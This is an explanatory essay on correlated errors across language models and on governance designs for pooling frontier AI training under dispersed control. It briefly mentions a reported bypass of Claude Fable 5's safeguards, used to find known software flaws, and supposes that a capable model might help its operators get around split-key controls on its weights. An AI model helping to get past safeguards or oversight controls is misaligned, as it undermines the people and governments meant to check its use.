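Bommasani and colleagues asked in 2022 whether AI systems built from the same components would fail the same people. A year later, Toups and colleagues found similar outcomes across machine-learning systems already in use. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language models, using results from two public leaderboards. They checked how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

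| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company were more alike, but accuracy could have a larger effect. On HELM, sharing a developer raised the rate of identical wrong answers by about 2 percentage points. The rate rose by about 14 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

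Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the firms used a varied set of language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so this figure doesn't measure unfair rejections. If all the firms had used one model, 75% would have had no interviews, so even imperfect variety helped many applicants.

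The firms themselves did best when they used recent models from several companies. Those models made more similar mistakes than randomly chosen models would have, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

### Hard questions or similar models?

Two models can fail together without sharing a flaw if some questions are harder than others. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions. Each model gets 5% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones wrong, and their errors are independent within each group. Each model is then wrong on 27.5% of questions overall. If we ignored difficulty, we would expect both to be wrong on 7.6% of questions (27.5% × 27.5%), but both are wrong on 12.6%.

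*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the leaderboard data with a method from psychology that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

However, the method learns which questions are hard from the models' own mistakes. If every model has the same blind spot, the method treats the questions that expose it as merely difficult. Jo and colleagues showed this by analysing only OpenAI's models, which seemed almost unrelated. The similarity between them reappeared as the team added other companies' models. Goel and colleagues had found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so the two teams disagree about how much of the similarity is explained by difficulty.

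Why two models fail together hardly matters to a hospital choosing a back-up. If both miss the same tumour, the patient is no better off if the scan was hard to read. The adjusted figures are more useful to developers who want to know whether training their models differently would help.

### Tests of newer models

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%) that every model got wrong. The correlations between pairs of models would have predicted only 2.3%.

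Correlations between pairs may not show this because they don't determine how often all the models in a group fail together. Suppose three models answer four questions. In the first case, all three fail on the first question, and each fails alone on one of the others. In the second, no model fails on the first question, and a different pair fails on each of the others. Each model fails twice and each pair fails together once in both cases, but only the first case has a question that no model can answer.

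The format of the test also matters. For each of 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model chose the right answer. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers to the same questions, there were ten that no model got right. With many models and few options, a model can be right by luck, so multiple-choice tests may make a group of models look safer than it is. Chen works for a company and published the study alone as a preprint, and the totals are small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

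The best single model in the maths test was wrong on about 54 problems, and at least one other model solved 37 of them. So the models do differ, but a user has to know which one to believe, and voting often doesn't reveal this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the 90.5% the best model scored alone. When several models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. In software, too, Nogueira and colleagues found that no group of models beat the best single one.

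Another way to describe correlated errors is by the number of independent models that would give an equally precise average. For N models with an average error correlation of r, that number is N/(1 + (N − 1)r). *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models classify software. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to estimate unfamiliar quantities.

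| Task | Models or people | Correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 3 models | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Forecasting | 3 people | 0.1–0.3 | 1.9–2.5 |
| Classifying software | 5 models | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| Estimating quantities | 15 small models | 0.59 | 1.6 |

Asking a second model still helps more than asking the same one again. In the estimation study, repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.91, so 15 of them were worth only 1.1 independent answers.

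But buying from another company doesn't always help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge which of two answers is better. Errors by leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Gemini. Similarity varies widely between pairs, however. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, but an average of 0.90 among a group of other models. A customer should therefore test a pair of models on its own work before treating one as a back-up for the other.

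Comparing patterns in models' writing may be an easier way to choose a pair. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compressed text from 38 models, much as a computer makes a zip file. Two models' combined text compresses better when they use similar patterns. The pairs with the least similar patterns scored 0.086 on a chance-corrected measure of shared wrong answers, compared with 0.167 for the most similar pairs. A weak link remained after the researchers allowed for accuracy and similarity in meaning.

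### Similar answers to open questions

Models may also resemble each other when a question has no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real chats and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them. They used software to represent each answer's meaning as a list of numbers, then compared the lists. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, for example, used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

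Some similarity is expected, because two answers to the same request will always have something in common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 80% for similarity. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so the shared request does not explain all of the similarity. Neither study collected answers from people for comparison.

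However, some answers are clearly more common than others. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. They could make the answers more varied by changing the instructions, without retraining the models. A company that wants more ideas from its model may therefore not need a second supplier. But varied metaphors don't show that two models will avoid the same mistake in a medical diagnosis.

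### Why are models alike?

Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes. Four seem likely, and more developers would not remove most of them.

Even with more developers, models would probably still share training data. Much of their information about the world comes from the same public internet, so a common error there can enter many models. An additional developer would help more if it trained on different books, languages or scientific records.

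Distillation, or training on another model's answers, could become more common if more developers were following the leaders. Jiang and colleagues suggest AI-written text in the training data may explain some of the similarity they found, but they could not check because developers keep the data secret.

Developers would also keep using common tests and training methods if they all competed on the same leaderboards. In an early analysis, Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more strongly with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions. They also found that a different internal design might not be enough to make models more varied. Customers could encourage variety by rewarding good results on private tests that reflect their own needs.

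Shared base models, such as Kimi K2.5, which Cursor used to build Composer 2, are the easiest cause of similarity between models to remove. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a basic design raised the rate of identical wrong answers among models on the Hugging Face leaderboard by nearly 8 percentage points. If ten companies adapt one open-weight model, customers can choose between sellers, but any fault from pre-training may remain in all ten products.

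A single project could avoid some of these problems by training several models on different data. If only one of them got the best data, the project would have to accept lower accuracy in the others. Competing developers also have little reason to accept lower accuracy for the sake of variety, since customers usually judge each model separately.

### Banks and traders

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness in a widely used model could make many financial firms misjudge the same risks, and that firms might not be able to switch quickly if a major supplier failed. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, three companies accounted for 44% of British financial firms' mentions of outside model suppliers. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from major economies, reported in October 2025 that authorities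 were still at an early stage of monitoring such dependence and lacked good data.

There is less evidence about whether AI traders would all buy or sell at once. In 2025, the economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated classic trading experiments with language models in place of people. The models followed the crowd less than people had and relied more on their own information. Instructions to maximise profit could still lead them to follow the crowd.

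Traders can also act alike without copying each other, if they interpret the same news in the same way. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) tested this kind of similarity in simple games where players chose between options. When players had nothing to gain from matching or differing, the AI agents' choices were much more alike than people's. The games did not involve trading, so the result only suggests what might happen in a market.

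### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, a few days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the American government ordered the company to stop foreigners from using it, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, according to Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* Anthropic also withdrew Claude Mythos 5.

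Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which somebody used the method to find a few minor, known software flaws. It argued that this was no reason to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass.

Americans also lost access, although the order did not apply to them. A business with a second supplier could have moved its work there, even if both suppliers' models made similar mistakes. But if the government had applied the same standard to every developer, the business might have lost access to the second model too. Anthropic warned that such a standard would stop nearly all new releases. Foreign customers are especially exposed to this risk because one government has authority over most of the leading suppliers.

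On 24 August, a technical failure hit several of Anthropic's models at once, including Fable 5, which was back in service by then. The company's status page listed errors in Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, according to Outlook Business' *Claude Down! Users Report Outage Across Chat, Code And API*. Users had trouble with the chatbot, the programming tool and the API. A customer who used two Claude models as back-ups for each other could have lost access to both.

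### Sending each task to a different model

In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) propose using variety more deliberately, by choosing from thousands of specialised models instead of sending every request to one general model. Judge models would test what each model does well, and a router would send each request to the most suitable one. A legal question might go to a model trained on recent cases, and simple arithmetic to a cheap one. The researchers expect better answers at lower cost, and more opportunities for small developers.

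The paper argues largely by comparison with other fields, such as the division of labour in economics. It also cites Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a large group's majority vote is very reliable if each member is right more often than not and members make mistakes independently. Language models usually don't meet the second condition. Several of the paper's authors work at Martian, which develops model routers.

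The judges may also be biased. Goel and colleagues found that judge models gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after allowing for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model. A router that relied on these marks would send work to the less accurate model.

Chen measured how much accuracy could be gained by routing each question to one of 15 general-purpose models. The best single model answered 92.3% of a mixed set of questions correctly, and a perfect router would have reached 96.7%. A router that used only the question achieved about 9% of that possible gain, which could have been chance. Three more advanced routers did no better. One of them, a language model given a description of each model, sent every question to the best single model.

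These results don't rule out gains from specialised models, which Chen did not test. The evidence that routing can save money is better. Chen had a cheap model answer each question several times and passed the question to an expensive model if the answers disagreed. This was about 11 percentage points more accurate than randomly dividing the questions between the two models at the same cost. Three different models of similar quality also beat three attempts by the best single model, by an average of 2.7 points.

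A router that is poor at predicting which model will give the best answer can still switch suppliers during an outage, because it only needs to detect that one supplier has stopped responding. But if most businesses used the same router, its failure could cut them off from every model at once.

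## Can training be pooled while control stays dispersed?

Governments could pool training and still disperse control, but only if people outside the project hold something its leaders can't easily take back, such as copies of older models or part of the key to the newest one. Most designs rely mainly on rules and boards, which a government could later change. By late 2026, no government had pooled frontier training.

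Any design has to specify who trains the models, who controls the project, who gets access, and what would stop the project from breaking its own rules.

### A project limited to pre-training

Forethought suggests that a single project could do only pre-training and safety testing. It would have to share models close to its best with several companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. In a more detailed version, only the project could increase the compute used for pre-training, and more than five companies would turn its models into products. The law would ban the project from selling to the public or lobbying politicians, and inspectors would watch it closely. Who would run the project and appoint the inspectors remains open.

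Competition between the companies would keep prices down for users, but the project would still need a limit on what it charged the companies. The project would save little duplicated work unless it took over the developers' experiments as well as their final training runs, because the final runs use only a small share of their research computing.

Developers would keep racing in post-training, where they have made much of their recent progress. The project would also post-train some models itself, to build AI agents for its own research. It would therefore have the newest models and the best tools for improving them, even if it never sold anything to the public.

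### Rules for the leading developer

Governments could instead leave several developers in place and require the leader to share its models. Forethought has proposed rules on cheap access and the sale of older weights. Each company would keep control of its own training, a regulator would enforce the rules, and competitors would have a strong reason to report violations.

The rule on weights covers models trained with a tenth of the leader's effective compute, so it adjusts if progress speeds up. At the recent growth rate, effective compute grows tenfold in about ten months. If it grew as much in a month as it now does in a year, tenfold growth would take less than four weeks, and competitors would get the weights much sooner. A rule that made the leader sell its weights after a fixed ten months would then leave competitors far behind.

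However, effective compute is hard to measure from outside. The leader would know most about how much its methods had improved, and could delay a sale by understating the gap between its old and new models. Each sale would also create another copy of the weights that could be stolen. API access avoids this risk, but the leader could cut it off at any time, whereas competitors could keep running weights they had bought.

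### A partnership between the United States and its allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes a partnership between the American government, allied democracies and leading companies. It would order the next generation of chips in advance, train one frontier model as a pilot, and expand if the pilot worked. Later, chip makers could sell their newest chips to the partnership first, or even exclusively. Other developers would then have to join, train smaller models or build on the partnership's models.

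The partnership could sell access directly, or send the weights to licensed companies and public agencies in each member country. The recipients would adapt the model and sell access locally, while inspectors checked that nobody copied it or trained it to do something dangerous. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium for power stations in many countries.

Control would be much less dispersed than access. Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions and to consult its allies without giving them votes. The data centres would be in the United States, under American security agencies. Allies could object or leave, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could threaten to withhold parts of the chip supply chain. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for defence against China, which makes their threat less credible.

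Belfield ranks this partnership above both private companies and a national project on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and preventing misuse. It ranks second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's judgements, and the advantage on misuse depends on allies having enough influence to stop an American decision.

### A government project with internal brakes

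*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make a project under direct American government control less dangerous, without taking a position on whether it should exist. Under its proposal, Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the power to block larger training runs and risky uses of a model inside the project.

Staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before and after pre-training, before using a model internally, and before giving it more permissions. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. Any technical employee or the president could trigger a short halt. Longer halts would need approval from more senior people, and the board would decide when training resumed. One team would audit the project's safety work, and another would estimate its risks.

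These rules could make a dangerous training run easier to stop than it would be among competing companies. They would do much less to stop a president from misusing a model that had passed its safety tests, because the board would have no say over strategic uses. Hastings-Woodhouse treats the concentration of power as a separate problem. Public access would also be a separate decision, since the safety features mainly cover how the project develops and uses its own models.

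### An international project

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes giving allied governments formal votes. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to train the models. Members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project only if the project approved and could check that the model would not automate AI research. That limit is about twice the compute used in the largest known training run, Grok 4's.

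Other countries, including China, could buy shares and become members. Countries that stayed out but obeyed the limit would receive some of the profits and could buy access to released models. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

The United States would own 52% of the project and could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions would include choosing the developer, releasing a model, changing the treaty and setting limits on the AI's instructions, such as a ban on loyalty to one person or country. Each would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block any of these decisions, but so could any four of the nine founders.

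Without the requirement for founders' agreement, the United States could pass the two-thirds threshold alone. The proposal sets aside 23% of the shares for later buyers. If only the other 77% carried votes, the United States' 52% would give it 67.5% of the votes at the start, just over two-thirds. The same would happen if companies bought the remaining shares, because companies would not get votes. The draft treaty mentions only the two-thirds vote, so it would need to include the founders' rule to prevent the United States from deciding everything alone.

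Physical controls would support the votes. Every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders.

One way to do this is Shamir's Secret Sharing. In its simplest form, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each member gets a different point on the line. A member with only one point learns nothing about the key, because a line through that point could cross the axis at any height. Any two members can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key. With a more complicated curve, the founders could require six points instead of two.

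Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that these details might matter so much because the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice if AI progress were extremely fast. If several governments were involved, the others could oppose one that became authoritarian. Forethought also wants the arrangement to be temporary, so that members must renegotiate it, and each country's share of the votes to stay fixed, so that no country can gain influence by rapidly increasing its population.

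The proposal's author tentatively favours an international project but has become more doubtful since first writing about it. AI may speed up its own development less than the author expected, and ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe. Either would weaken the case for such an unusual organisation.

### A partnership without the United States or China

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries outside the United States and China pool their computing power, researchers and data. The main training would take place at a few central sites. Member governments would oversee the project, but its appointed leaders would run it from day to day. Members would share licences to the models equally or in proportion to their contributions, and their own companies would adapt the models and build products.

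Members' different interests would make it harder for the project to withhold a model from all of them. Countries that hosted their own chips could continue some work if they left, but most of those chips would come from American companies. Dividing a training run between countries can also slow it down. In one experiment that Belfield cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way.

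Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the largest computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion. A group of rich countries could afford these sums, but keeping up with the leaders would cost more. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

Hiring may also be harder than the proposal suggests. Although 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers work in or come from countries other than the United States and China, that count includes people who left those countries long ago, and it doesn't measure how many would return.

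This design pools training among its members, but if it succeeded, it would add another frontier developer. It might therefore make its members less dependent on American companies while adding to the race. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible project would encourage others to compete on safety.

### A global project as the way out of a limit

Finke considers how countries might eventually relax an international limit on training compute. One possible condition, which Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a closely monitored global AI project. The project could train larger models while everyone else remained under the original limit. Countries would still need to agree on how to vote, who could use the models and what the project should do if its models became dangerous.

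A global project could spend more time on safety without the risk that a competitor would overtake it. The project's existence would be easy to verify, but would be only moderate evidence that further AI development was safe. The project might also become more powerful than any of its members. If the agreement required a particular country to join, that country could keep the limit in place for everyone by staying out.

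Finke recommends a less ambitious first step, a five-year limit during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. Countries could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

### How the designs compare

The table compares each design with the separate companies of late 2026. Nobody has tried any of these designs for frontier AI, so the entries are judgements about their likely effects.

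| Design | Capability | Duplication | Racing | Security | Concentration of power | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training project | Modest gain | Slightly less | Moves to post-training | Better at the source, but more copies | High | Low |
| Sharing rules for the leader | Little change | Slightly less | Smaller reward for winning | Worse if it sells weights | Lower | Moderate |
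| Allied partnership | Modest gain | Less | Less in the West | Better than companies | High | Low |
| American government project | Modest gain | Less | Less at home | Probably strongest | Very high | Low |
| International project | Modest gain | Less | Less if major powers join | Strong, but at many sites | High, with shared brakes | Low |
| Partnership without the US or China | Gain for members | More worldwide | Possibly more | Another target | Lower worldwide | Moderate, but costly |
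| Global project after a limit | Slower at first | Least | Least | Unclear with so many members | Very high | Very low |

The designs that would reduce racing the most also concentrate the most power and are among the hardest to adopt. Rules on sharing are easier to introduce because governments can test them on existing companies, but they would do little to slow everyone down.

### Can a monopoly's checks last?

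Forethought argues that checks on a single project would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A monopoly could ignore its board or withdraw access and lose nothing unless a government stopped it, and a government that ran the project might not want to stop it.

The Manhattan Project gives allies a reason to worry about pooling training. Belfield recounts that Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists, but the United States kept them out of decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war. An ally's threat to withdraw its help carries much less weight once the project has succeeded.

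Competition also depends partly on policy, since a government can approve a merger or take control of every developer. But competition continues by default, whereas a board has authority only as long as the project's leaders obey it.

The best reply is to build a project that can't continue without other people's cooperation. Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. If the chips also needed a new approval each month, the project would stop if its partners did nothing. Its leaders would have to defeat the controls to continue over a partner's objection.

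Split keys could provide similar protection, but the protection is weaker if the key holders all depend on the same powerful country. Suppose the American government wanted to misuse the international project's model and needed five of the other eight founders to unlock the weights. If each founder had a 30% chance of cooperating, independently of the others, the government would succeed about 6% of the time. If instead a single American threat had a 30% chance of persuading all eight and otherwise persuaded none, it would succeed 30% of the time.

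A founder could use these controls to shut down the data centres by mistake or to gain a concession. If each of the nine founders had a 2% chance of doing so in a given year, there would be a 17% chance of at least one such shutdown that year. To make the design more acceptable to the United States, Forethought suggests that each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. But if the other founders owned half of the chips and destroyed them all, the United States would lose only about five months of growth in training compute.

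Split keys would not protect a model while it was running, because the data centre would have to unlock the weights. Soldiers could seize the building, and a very capable model might help its operators get around the controls. Keeping half the data centres abroad would limit what one government could seize, but a stolen copy of the weights could run anywhere with enough chips.

Sharing older weights would give outsiders a model to use if the project cut them off, but its value would fall quickly. If the model started with a tenth of the leader's effective compute and they couldn't improve it, it would have less than a hundredth after the leader grew for a year at the recent rate. Outsiders would need their own chips and skilled staff to compete again. Finke notes that the fastest frontier data centre took about four months to build, so former partners might rebuild quite quickly if they had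 prepared.

Such preparation would give up some of the benefits of pooling, because partners would have to maintain chips and research teams that the project didn't strictly need. It would also make the project's promises much more credible. The reply is strongest for a project spread across several countries that could each manage alone for a while, and weak for a purely national project, where one government would control the chips, the weights and the inspectors.

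### How far governments have moved

The main American and European programmes do not include a shared frontier model. The United States has coordinated oversight and some scientific computing, and European governments have planned shared data centres.

The Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force grew out of the White House Accord. It deals with oversight of separate developers and does not pool their training.

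The Genesis Mission is closer to a joint computing project. In November 2025, Trump ordered the Department of Energy to connect national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers could train AI models for science. This pools some public resources, but companies still train their own general-purpose frontier models.

The European Union plans to add computing capacity that a joint frontier project could use. According to Abecassis and colleagues, Germany's Jupiter supercomputer had 24,000 AI chips in November 2025, and the EU planned five "Gigafactories" by 2027 with at least 100,000 chips each, or at least 500,000 in total. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading American developers by computing power, was already using the equivalent of about 615,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025. The European chips may be faster than H100s, but they would be divided among several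 sites and many users. Training one frontier model on them would require a further agreement like the one Abecassis and colleagues propose.

Hastings-Woodhouse reports that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. Belfield thinks full nationalisation of the AI companies is very unlikely, because buying them would cost trillions of dollars and taking them without payment would face strong legal and political opposition.

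The US Defense Production Act lets the government control the distribution of essential materials and require companies to accept contracts for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a president might use these powers to reserve most AI chips for one project, which would effectively prevent frontier training elsewhere. It is disputed whether the law allows this without approval from Congress or the courts. Belfield reads the Act more narrowly, as mainly a way to make companies fill government orders first. Chip allocation could therefore centralise training before any government had decided who should control it.
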